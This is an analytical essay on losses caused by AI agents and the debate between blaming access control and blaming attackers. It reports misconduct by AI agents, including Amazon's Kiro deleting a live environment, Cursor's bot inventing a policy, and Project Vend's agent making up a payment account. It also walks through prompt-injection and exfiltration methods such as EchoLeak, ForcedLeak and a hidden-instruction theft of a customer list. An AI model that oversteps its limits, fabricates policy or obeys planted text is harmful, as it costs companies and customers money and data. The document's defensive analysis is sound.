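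Later experiments found that agents' purchases can go wrong even when the shop isn't fake. *Magentic Marketplace*, published by Microsoft researchers in November 2025, describes a simulated market in which some agents bought from others. Buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received over better ones that arrived later. When sellers tried to manipulate them, some models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, sent all their payments to the dishonest sellers, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Those models are now old, so the results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how often current agents make them.

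*Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilds incidents, including a purchase from a look-alike shop, and tests more recent models on them. Agents rarely caused harm in the project's matched controls, where the researchers had removed the suspected trap. Most of the exceptions came from two shopping tests, so the trap cannot explain all of the bad purchases in those tests.

### Ordinary business payments

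There are few well-documented cases of an agent paying a false invoice, issuing a large mistaken refund or ordering the wrong stock for a real company. The most detailed record of an agent losing money in ordinary trade comes from an experiment, *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic's staff.

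The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and customers talked it into discounts. For a time, it told people to pay into an account that it had made up. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost about $15. The model is more than a year old and the sums were small, but these were ordinary commercial errors, and most happened without a stolen password or a technical attack.

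Companies may have suffered similar losses that never became public. A firm that pays the wrong supplier can ask for the money back and correct its books without telling anyone, and an agent's mistake looks much like a clerk's in the ledger. Cryptocurrency transfers are public, which helps explain why they dominate the reported cases. Kumar and colleagues could not analyse financial losses or how much authority the agent had, because public incident reports gave too little information about either.

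The real number may still be low, because many finance departments compare each invoice with an order and a delivery note, and require a second person to approve large payments. These checks also apply to payments that an agent prepares within such a process. Kumar and colleagues note that reports seldom mention controls that worked, so if a bookkeeper caught an agent's false invoice, the incident would probably not be made public. The shortage of known cases is therefore only weak evidence of whether the real number is low or high.

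Runaway computing bills are another poorly documented loss. An agent incurs a charge each time it calls a model or rents a server, so one stuck in a loop can cost its owner a lot of money even if it never makes a mistaken payment. Developers share stories about such bills, but rarely with an invoice or confirmation from the supplier. Businesses can check whether their supplier's budget setting stops the spending, since many only send a warning.

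### How a signed mandate authorises a purchase

Payment companies are building ways to prove that a person authorised what an agent bought. Google published one, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It relies on *mandates*, which are cryptographically signed records of what the buyer has agreed to.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example needs 500 cardboard boxes for its kettles. In the original version of the protocol, a purchase with a person present goes roughly like this:

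1. The shop's manager asks the agent for 500 boxes that will hold a kettle, for no more than $400. An *intent mandate* records the request.
2. The agent finds a supplier. The supplier draws up a cart listing 500 boxes for $380 and signs it, which commits the supplier to that offer.
3. The manager sees the cart on a screen that the agent doesn't control, and approves it. The manager's device signs the cart, which becomes a *cart mandate*.
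4. A *payment mandate*, linked to the cart, tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part and that a person was present.
5. The companies handling the payment check the signatures, and the money moves.

A signature is a number that the device calculates from the exact text of the cart, *m*, and a secret key that never leaves the device:

σ = Sign(secret key, *m*)

Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature σ belongs to the text *m*. If the agent or a thief changes $380 to $3,800 after the manager has approved the cart, the text is no longer *m* and the check fails. Changing the quantity or the payee also makes the check fail.

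The signature doesn't protect the shop from a cart that was already wrong when the manager signed it. If the agent picked boxes two centimetres too short for the kettles, every check succeeds and the shop owns 500 useless boxes. Avoiding this depends on the manager reading the measurements before signing. People approve nearly all requests from coding agents, so a manager who signs thirty carts a day may not look closely at each one. A fraudulent supplier can also sign a cart, and its signature proves who made the offer but not that the boxes exist.

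The protocol also allows purchases when nobody is present. The manager signs the intent mandate in advance, with a price limit and other conditions, and the agent may then complete any purchase that meets them. This suits a shop that wants to reorder boxes overnight, but the manager can't check the size before the agent buys them. The mandate can only block a wrong order if it breaks a condition the manager included.

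Signed mandates would have helped more in one of the two cryptocurrency cases than in the other. Bankrbot made a transfer in response to a sentence in a public post, and a rule requiring the wallet owner's signature would have blocked it. Lobstar Wilde had its owner's permission to spend freely, so a signature alone would not have prevented the mistake. Pash would have needed to set a spending limit in the mandate, and the payment system would have needed to enforce that limit.

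Mandates leave better evidence for a later dispute because they record whether the buyer approved a particular cart or only a general request. That evidence could matter a good deal, because legal protection for a bad purchase by an agent is still "murky", according to *Can You Get Your Money Back* (Bramwell, 2026).

### The policy that Cursor's support bot invented

In April 2025, an AI program that answered support emails for the coding tool Cursor made up a company policy. Users had found that signing in on one computer logged them out on another, and one of them asked the company why. In a reply signed "Sam", the program told the user that each subscription now covered only one device, as a security measure.

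The invented answer was convincing because it explained what users could see happening. It also came from the company's official address and was not labelled as written by AI. Users spread the news on Reddit and the forum Hacker News, and some said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, then apologised and explained that people could use the product on several machines. A change to the login system had unintentionally caused the logouts. Cursor refunded the customer who had written in and began labelling support emails written by AI.

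Like the agent at Meta, Sam caused harm only through what it wrote, so limits on refunds or database access would have made no difference. The Air Canada chatbot made a similar mistake, but it promised a benefit, while Sam invented a restriction. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes a general pattern in which chatbots fill gaps with invented answers that sound like policy.

Newer models can still make up information. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* rebuilt four incidents in which an agent stated something false and someone relied on it. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each repeated the error in about a fifth of their sessions, while three other models never did. Four incidents are too few to rank the models, and most of the fabrications in the project's catalogue happened outside customer service.

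### Harm to customers and harm to the company

There are few well-documented cases from 2026 of a support agent changing the wrong account, giving away refunds or showing one customer's records to another. Of the five customer-facing incidents in the same catalogue, two involved instructions from an untrusted source, two involved invented statements, and one involved a high-impact action without the usual check. Five incidents are too few to show which failure is most common. The catalogue also covers only incidents that somebody made public, and a customer who receives a wrong answer may never find out that it was wrong.

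The same kind of mistake can affect a company and its customers differently. An agent that refunds someone who isn't owed anything loses the company money, though the customer is probably pleased. Wrongly refusing a refund hurts the customer but makes the company's accounts look slightly better, so a manager who judges the agent by the cost of refunds would see the refusal as a success, at least until the customer complains, leaves or sues.

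Leaked records harm the people they describe even if those people never learn of the leak. The company's relations with its customers suffer only if they find out, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an agent has kept their data private. The false policy at Cursor, by contrast, did most users little harm, since they could still use several machines, but the company lost subscriptions within hours because the story spread faster than the correction.

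Some agents harm customers by continuing to answer them without ever passing them to someone who can solve the problem. This rarely produces an incident that a database could record. A California rule that takes effect on 1 January 2027 addresses the problem. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), businesses will have to try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call the customer back.

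## The view that poor access control is to blame

Many computer security specialists see little new in these losses. In their view, an agent is a fallible program, and its mistakes cause large losses when someone has given it access its task didn't require. The remedies for excess access are decades old, so they think companies can deploy agents if they follow ordinary security practices.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) largely takes this view. Its *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two staff members, describes many of the problems with agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". People lend agents their passwords, give them keys that never expire and grant them wider access than the work needs. They also run agents on their own computers with all of their user permissions.

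### The outage at Amazon

The best-known dispute over this view concerns Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. TechTarget recounts that on 19 February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's internal use of its AI tools had triggered at least two outages. The Decoder summarises what four people told the newspaper about the main outage. In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, let Kiro change a system that customers use. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the whole setup in which the software ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Gizmodo adds that Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but this time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions.

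Amazon replied the next day in *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". Someone had incorrectly set up a role, which is a named bundle of permissions, and Amazon argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual change. It said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had enquired about it. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

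The two accounts of the December outage can both be right, because the outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose it. Amazon doesn't deny in its post that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's sources agreed that the permissions were unusually broad. Amazon's comparison with other tools is fair about the permissions but less convincing about the agent's choice. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody wrote that instruction, and an engineer might have found a less drastic repair. Amazon's internal postmortem might show what the engineers asked Kiro to do, but without it outsiders can't tell how a person would have handled the same job.

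Both accounts are open to doubt, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Several employees said the second outage involved Amazon Q Developer, another Amazon coding tool, while Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

A similar argument followed in March over outages at Amazon's shopping site. Fortune reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. Amazon responded that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. The deletion doesn't show whether AI contributed to the other incidents, because staff could have removed the reference either because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

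After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which fits its diagnosis of poor access control. But Amazon supplies access-control tools to many other companies and says it got its own controls wrong, so ordinary security discipline is evidently harder to maintain than it sounds.

### What one key can reach

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege for both users and programs in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when no one intends harm.

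Under least privilege, a credential should permit exactly the actions the task needs. Any other action it permits adds risk without helping with the work.

Suppose the online shop from the earlier example gives its refund agent the key the owner created when she opened the business. The table compares that key with one made for a single refund on the broken kettle.

| | The owner's key | A key for one refund |
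|---|---|---|
| Orders it can read | All of them, with every customer's name and address | Order 4417 |
| Refunds it can make | Any amount, on any order, to any card | Up to 60 dollars on order 4417, to the card that paid |
| Products and prices | Change or delete any of them | No access |
| The shop's bank details | Change where the income from sales goes | No access |
| Other keys | Create new ones with any permission | No access |
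| When it stops working | When somebody cancels it | After 15 minutes |

With the narrow key, the payment service would reject a refund on a stranger's order, a payout of 2,400 dollars, or refunds to everyone who bought a kettle from the same batch. It would also reject a refund to a different card, even if a hidden instruction had fooled the agent into requesting one. But it would still refund a kettle that was four years old or had never broken, because the key allows a refund on order 4417.

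The narrow key protects the shop only if the agent can't choose what it covers. An agent that could request a key for any order might request one for the wrong order. A conventional program therefore has to issue the key, taking the order number from the customer's signed-in account and the limit from the original receipt. The shop may have to build that program itself, and the key can only be as narrow as the payment service allows.

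### The confused deputy

A program that works for several people can use its own authority to do something for a user who isn't allowed to do it. Norm Hardy named this the *confused deputy* problem in 1988. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records. A user without that permission asked the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records.

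The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies in four other countries, gives a hypothetical example of the same problem. An agent that installs security updates can write to any file on the company's devices. A dishonest employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, destroying records that the employee had no permission to delete. In another scenario, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the attack takes longer to detect.

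The access-control remedy is to let the agent act with no more authority than the person asking, rather than to train it to recognise such requests. The system then refuses to delete the logs however innocent the request sounds. The same rule applies when one agent passes work to another. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, which develops identity standards, lists the ability to hand over only some of one's permissions as one of the features that sharing needs. NIST points to the Transaction Tokens specification, which is meant to carry increasingly limited permissions along a chain of people and agents.

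Better access control works when the person asking an agent to do something lacks the authority to do it. It helps much less when a finance manager asks an agent to process the day's invoices and one invoice contains a hidden instruction. The manager is allowed to pay suppliers, so the agent is too.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

If an employee lends an agent a password, the logs show only that the employee acted. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it. In a typical arrangement, access then works like this:

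1. The company registers the agent and records whom it works for.
2. When a job begins, the agent's software proves its identity with a secret key and requests access for that job.
3. An authorisation server, which applies the company's rules, issues a token. The token lists the permitted actions, the one service that should accept it and the time at which it expires.
4. The service checks the token every time the agent calls a tool.
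5. The token expires when the job should be over.

Established standards cover most of these steps. SPIFFE gives programs provable identities, and OAuth 2.0, which many websites already use to connect accounts, governs how a server issues tokens. Step 4 matters because some systems check permissions only when the agent starts. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer support agent that relies on that first check. An attacker who takes over one of the agent's components can use account functions that should have required a new check, and move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

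Making credentials expire limits the harm when people leave them lying around. The agent at PocketOS found a token in an unrelated file, and that token would have been useless if it had expired when the job it was made for ended.

Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who holds a copy. A newer method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession, makes the software sign each request with a private key that is never sent with the token. With this method, a thief who copied tokens from a supplier like Drift would also need the private keys to use them.

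### Making deletion reversible

Permissions will sometimes be wrong, so holders of this view also want companies to be able to recover. The cheapest precaution is to keep test and live systems apart. Each needs its own database and credentials, not just a different name, so that a command meant for the test system fails if the agent sends it to the live one.

Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The service hides the data immediately but erases it only after a fixed period, such as the 48 hours Railway now allows. The delay offers little protection if the agent's credential also lets it shorten the delay or erase the hidden data early.

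Backups need similar separation. A company can keep them in a different account, under credentials the agent can't access, and let the backup program add copies but not delete old ones. Even then, the company loses whatever it recorded after the last copy, which could be a full day's orders if it backs up every night. It also has to practise restoring its backups, because an untested one may be incomplete or unreadable.

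The Australian Signals Directorate recommends protecting logs in the same way, by running agents where they cannot write to the logs and requiring a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out. A company can then reconstruct what an agent did without relying on the agent's own explanation.

### What the security agencies recommend

On 1 May, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance from the "Five Eyes", the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They largely agree that access is the problem. They advise companies to manage agent security within their existing security frameworks, and never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also recommend giving agents temporary credentials and barring them from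 changing their own privileges.

The agencies are much less willing to recommend using agents. They advise organisations to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution, or dropping the task, would carry less risk. They warn that controls designed for people do not always work for agents, and that the relevant standards are still immature. A company that followed this advice literally could not let an agent approve payments to suppliers, and probably could not let one read customer records. The agencies wrote partly for governments and operators of critical infrastructure, so a small shop may reasonably accept more risk. Still, their guidance supports the access controls this view recommends more than it supports the view's confidence in them.

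NIST's own work is also less settled than its blog post might suggest. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposing a project that would use commercial products in a laboratory to show how existing standards could apply to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. The project would begin with agents inside a company that controls both the agents and the systems they use, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

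The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference talk. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. A second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. In November, the laboratory demonstration was still only planned. NCCoE invites comments on a rolling basis on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper used "AI".) A company deploying an agent today can use mature standards for credentials, but NIST has not yet published a tested example of how to combine them for agents.

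### Whether permissions can be narrow enough

Critics object that an agent is useful because its authority is broad. A company gives it a job without listing the steps, and if someone has to list them all to write the permissions, conventional software might do the job just as well. Even permissions that fit the job perfectly allow serious errors. An agent that may pay suppliers can pay the wrong supplier, or pay the right one twice. A reader commenting on NIST's post wrote, "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." In the notation above, these errors lie inside *T*, so removing everything outside *T* can't prevent them.

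Companies already give agents this kind of work. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company Alphabet, told investors in February 2026 that the company was deploying agents to "pay and reconcile invoices", according to The Stack.

NIST also concedes that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a software flaw or find a forgotten credential that gives it more access. A company therefore has to restrict the agent's own token and also find and remove the other credentials within the agent's reach.

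Defenders of the view reply that a broad job doesn't require broad access at every moment. An agent that pays forty invoices a day can use forty short-lived tokens, each for one payment. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a token specify details such as the payee and the amount. A conventional program can take those details from an approved order and from a list of suppliers' bank accounts that the agent can't edit. The payment system then refuses a payment to a stranger, or one for ten times the price, because the token doesn't permit it.

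Some errors will get through, as they do with human clerks, and a spending limit caps their cost. If the payment system enforces a daily limit *c*, and the company notices a problem within *d* days, the total loss *L* cannot exceed the limit multiplied by the delay:

*L* ≤ *c* × *d*

With a limit of 2,000 dollars a day and a review every seven days, the company can lose at most 14,000 dollars between reviews. The manager can decide whether the agent is worth that risk without predicting how it will behave.

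Defenders are more cautious about relying on human approval for decisions that permissions can't settle. NIST compares frequent approval requests to attacks that flood people with login prompts until they accept one. The Australian Signals Directorate still recommends human approval for high-impact actions, but wants the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it.

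The defenders' reply is strong for payments that a program can compare with an order, and for deletions that the company can reverse. It also draws support from evidence that an agent's environment explains more of the harm than the choice of model does. The reply is weaker for work in which the right action depends on what a text means. A list of approved accounts can't show whether an answer to a customer describes the company's policy correctly, or whether a summary for a partner reveals too much. A daily limit doesn't help much with data either, because one message can contain the whole customer list.

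## The view that attackers are the main danger

An agent receives its deployer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Some security researchers conclude that anyone who can get an agent to read their text may be able to use its authority, even if the company has set its permissions carefully. These researchers worry about accidents too, but they consider attackers the greater danger because attackers deliberately look for the most valuable thing the agent can reach.

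The best-known proponent of this view is Simon Willison, a software developer and one of the people who independently coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. On 8 August 2026 he divided the safety problems of coding agents into accidental damage, such as deleting the wrong files, and prompt injection, which he called "the one I worry about more".

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) shares much of Willison's reasoning. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection. On 20 August 2026 the agency advised companies not to rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also told them to count every key and logged-in session an agent holds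 as part of the agent's "blast radius", or what a failure could damage. That advice covers agents' unintended actions as well as attacks, so the agency doesn't rank the two dangers as Willison does.

### How planted text becomes an action

Many security specialists compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into an ordinary field on a web page, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by setting the command in advance, so that the database treats whatever the visitor types only as data.

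David C argues that nothing in how a language model works separates instructions from material to read. The model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can label outside content or train the model to give it less weight, which makes the model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't rule it out.

Suppose the online shop has an agent that can read suppliers' emails, search the shop's files and send replies. An attack could go like this:

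1. The attacker emails the shop an ordinary price list that also contains an instruction in white text on a white background.
2. An employee asks the agent to summarise the morning's emails from suppliers. The agent opens the price list, as it should.
3. The surrounding software adds the email's text, including the invisible line, to the text that already holds the employee's request.
4. The model predicts what comes next. If the planted line has enough influence, the model produces a tool call that searches for the customer list.
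5. The software runs the search with the shop's credentials and returns the list. The model then produces another call, which emails the list to the attacker.
6. The agent finishes the summary, and the employee sees nothing unusual.

The attacker never logged in to anything. Permission checks would not have stopped the theft if the employee was allowed to search those files and write to outside addresses. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call against a verified user's permissions, and acknowledges this limit. If planted text causes an agent to act with the user's own authority, only the gateway's rules on details such as recipients and the number of calls can restrain the agent.

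David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, after the confused deputy problem. Programmers can fix an ordinary program to check whose request it is carrying out, but a model can't reliably identify the source of each piece of text. He therefore advises companies to assume that an attacker could do anything the agent's tools allow. If the risk is still unacceptable after a company limits those tools, he says, a language model may be wrong for the job.

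He also passes on a design rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a customer's complaint could then do only what the customer could do, so it could request a refund but not approve one. The rule is safe but restrictive, because many companies want an agent so that it can read a stranger's message and then do something the stranger can't.

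Filters that look for suspicious phrases are weaker, since an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly. Willison says that in security "99% is a failing grade". If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through. Real attempts aren't independent, because a filter that stops one email will usually stop an identical copy. But an attacker can vary the wording and learn from failures. David C points out that defenders may also spot an attack from failed tool calls while the attacker is still refining it.

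### Three kinds of access that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an outsider may have written, and it can send information out. The shop's email agent meets all three. If it couldn't open the shop's files, it could leak little beyond the emails themselves. If it read only what employees wrote, an outsider couldn't instruct it. If it couldn't send anything out, it might still write a misleading summary, but the customer list would stay inside the company.

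Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of these to remove, because an agent that can't read private data or outside content is much less useful. But an agent can send data out without an email tool. When a program displays a picture from the web, it sends the picture's address to another computer. An agent that writes the address can include a customer's details in it, and whoever runs that computer can read them in its records, even if there is no picture at that address.

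OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal and some business accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests for this reason. OpenAI says planted text may still reach the model and make its answers wrong. The company's security chief recommends the mode only for people at higher risk, because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined data thief.

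His rule is about stolen data, but an agent that can pay, delete or change things can do harm without private data. The person who took tokens from Grok's wallet needed only a public post. *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI*, by Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, describes a hypothetical attack on a system for tracking support tickets. The agents follow a hidden instruction to split every ticket into smaller ones. The number of tickets grows 100-fold and the system stops working, though no data has left the company.

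### Slack AI, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

According to Zhang and Jiang, the security company PromptArmor reported in August 2024 that planted text could make Slack AI, the assistant in a workplace messaging service, reveal credentials from private channels. Slack said at the time that it had patched the problem and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customers' data.

EchoLeak was more serious because Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and send out other data it had found.

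Microsoft had protections against this, and *EchoLeak* (2025) explains how the attack got past them. The attack's wording evaded a filter for injected prompts. Copilot removed links to outside sites, but missed links written in a less common format. Microsoft also restricted which sites could receive requests, but the approved list included a Microsoft Teams address that would fetch an outside page on Copilot's behalf.

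Reports called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything in the email. The employee did have to use Copilot, as Kumar and colleagues note. Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

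In September 2025, Sasi Levi and the company Noma Security disclosed an attack called ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions in a web form that a company used to collect potential customers' details and store them in Salesforce. The instructions would stay in the record until an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's agent, about that person. The agent could then send out other potential customers' email addresses in the web address of an image.

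Salesforce allowed pictures only from approved sites, but one approved site's registration had expired. The researchers registered the name and received the data on their own server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a mechanism to stop its agent from creating links to untrusted sites. Willison describes only the researchers' demonstration and mentions no victim.

### The attacks of 2026

Researchers found similar weaknesses in newer products. In January 2026 PromptArmor showed how to steal files through Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. By default the agent could contact only a short list of sites, but the list included Anthropic's own service. An attacker could plant text that made the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's account there, then collect them.

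Another demonstration, in May, used Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email its own user without approval, and the email could contain external images. Opening the email could send the attacker links for downloading the user's files from OneDrive, Microsoft's storage service.

In July, Ayush Paul got the Claude chatbot to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had stopped Claude from visiting web addresses it made up, which blocks the usual trick of adding stolen data to an address. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and told Claude it had to find the user's profile by following the links to spell out the name. Paul could then see in the site's records which letters Claude had chosen. Anthropic said it had already found the weakness, and has since closed it.

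In EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the attack on Claude Cowork, the data left through an address the vendor had approved. A company that keeps a list of approved sites should therefore check whether an outsider could collect data through each one, even if a reputable company owns the site.

None of these three demonstrations in 2026 involved a known victim. The theft from Grok's wallet in May did cost its owner money, though the owner later got most of it back. The attacker reached a program that could move funds immediately, so they didn't need to find a buyer for stolen data.

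### Hostile packages and tool servers

An attacker can also reach an agent through the software it uses, including packages, skills and tool servers. A package is a bundle of code that developers share, often through a public library. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular job. A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents. Any of these can be malicious from the start or become malicious after a company has approved it.

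Kodathala cites postmark-mcp, an email tool whose publisher released 15 clean versions before adding code to steal emails. A company that carefully reviewed any of those versions would have found nothing wrong.

In 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that many developers already trusted. LiteLLM lets a program use models from different suppliers through one interface, so it often has access to the keys for those suppliers' services. The attackers uploaded versions with a backdoor (hidden code that gives an outsider access) to PyPI, the main public library for the programming language Python. Kodathala reports about 47,000 downloads in the three hours these versions were available, a figure from the AI vendor Beam AI.

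That number doesn't show how many victims there were or what the attackers stole. Automated systems may download the same package many times, and some copies may never run. The three hours matter more to a company that installs new versions automatically, because it could have installed the backdoor before anyone had time to publish a warning.

The attackers didn't need to fool a language model. A malicious package runs as ordinary code, with the permissions of the program that loads it, so even a model that resists every planted instruction offers no protection. Skills and tool servers add another danger because the model reads their instructions and descriptions, where a hostile author can also plant text.

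Willison describes an attack on coding agents that would use both methods. A package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before testing the code, which is a normal request, but the program that downloads them is malicious. He doubts that any version of Anthropic's automated check could stop this. The danger also grows if agents choose packages themselves. In another of Recorded Future's hypothetical attacks, an agent with out-of-date security information picks a package with a backdoor and puts it into a live system before anyone notices.

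### Attackers who run their own agents

In autumn 2026, most official warnings about AI attacks concerned criminals and states using their own agents to break into organisations. A company can suffer such an attack even if it has no agents itself. The attacker's agent starts with no authority inside the company and must find a password or a security flaw to get in.

On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, a freely available program for testing a network's defences that attackers had begun to use against real targets. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints it. In some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. In one campaign, they took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions.

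The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) followed on 5 December. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The bureau now described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift to largely automated attacks. It named no victims (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

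Britain's NCSC reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had shown "a marked rise" since September, but it also said that none of the weaknesses involved was new and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Three weeks earlier, its chief executive had similarly said that the risk was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

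These warnings are therefore little evidence that prompt injection is becoming more common. They more strongly support those who blame poor access control, since the NCSC says that attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes. This matters to companies that use agents, because agents need keys. The FBI warns that attackers take over service accounts and access tokens because activity from them looks like normal business.

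Because emails, invoices and customer tickets can contain hidden prompts, the FBI also says that any internal system that reads them must be unable to make payments, change records or alter settings without human validation. The online shop's refund agent reads customers' complaints, so under this rule a person would have to approve every refund. This gives less protection if the person doesn't really check each one.

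### Why so few known losses involve injection

Most of the best-documented losses involved no attacker. Nobody tricked the agents at PocketOS, SaaStr or DataTalks.Club, and Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away by mistake. Critics of the view that attackers are the main danger argue that companies should focus on the failures that are already costing them money.

Researchers' reports can also make attacks seem more common than they are. Kumar and colleagues found realised harm in only 2 of the 199 records that came from responsible disclosure, in which a researcher typically tells the vendor about a flaw before publishing it. One security research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, and none of the 75 involved realised harm.

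Willison himself told *The Economist* in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". He predicted that coding agents would have a security disaster in 2026 comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, though he wrote in August that he would dearly like to be wrong. The theft from Grok's wallet, worth at most $200,000, was far smaller in scale.

The 2 in 199 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Responsible disclosure is meant to get a flaw fixed before anyone is hurt, so the low number is partly a sign that the system works. It can't be used to estimate how often criminals find a flaw first.

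Defenders of the view add that a company may never notice a theft, since copying data doesn't stop the business the way deleting a database does. In 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's research agent, which could read a user's Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email made the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to the attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent sent the data from its own servers, so the company's browsers and computers might have no record of it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August, and there was no evidence of a campaign against real victims.

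The argument that many thefts go unnoticed is more plausible for some losses than for others. A spy who copies a merger plan has good reason to hide the theft, but a criminal who wants a ransom has to contact the victim, and a stolen payment eventually shows up in the accounts. Hidden theft could explain why few cases are known, but that possibility isn't evidence that many more have occurred.

They also reply that attackers go where the value is, and that agents are only now getting access to it. David C points to SQL injection, which researchers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection. Recorded Future, which sells protection against such threats, also expects prompt injection to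 become a mainstream attack. It expects the first breach through agents to happen at a company that left its permissions on the default settings, so poor access control plays a large role even in this forecast.

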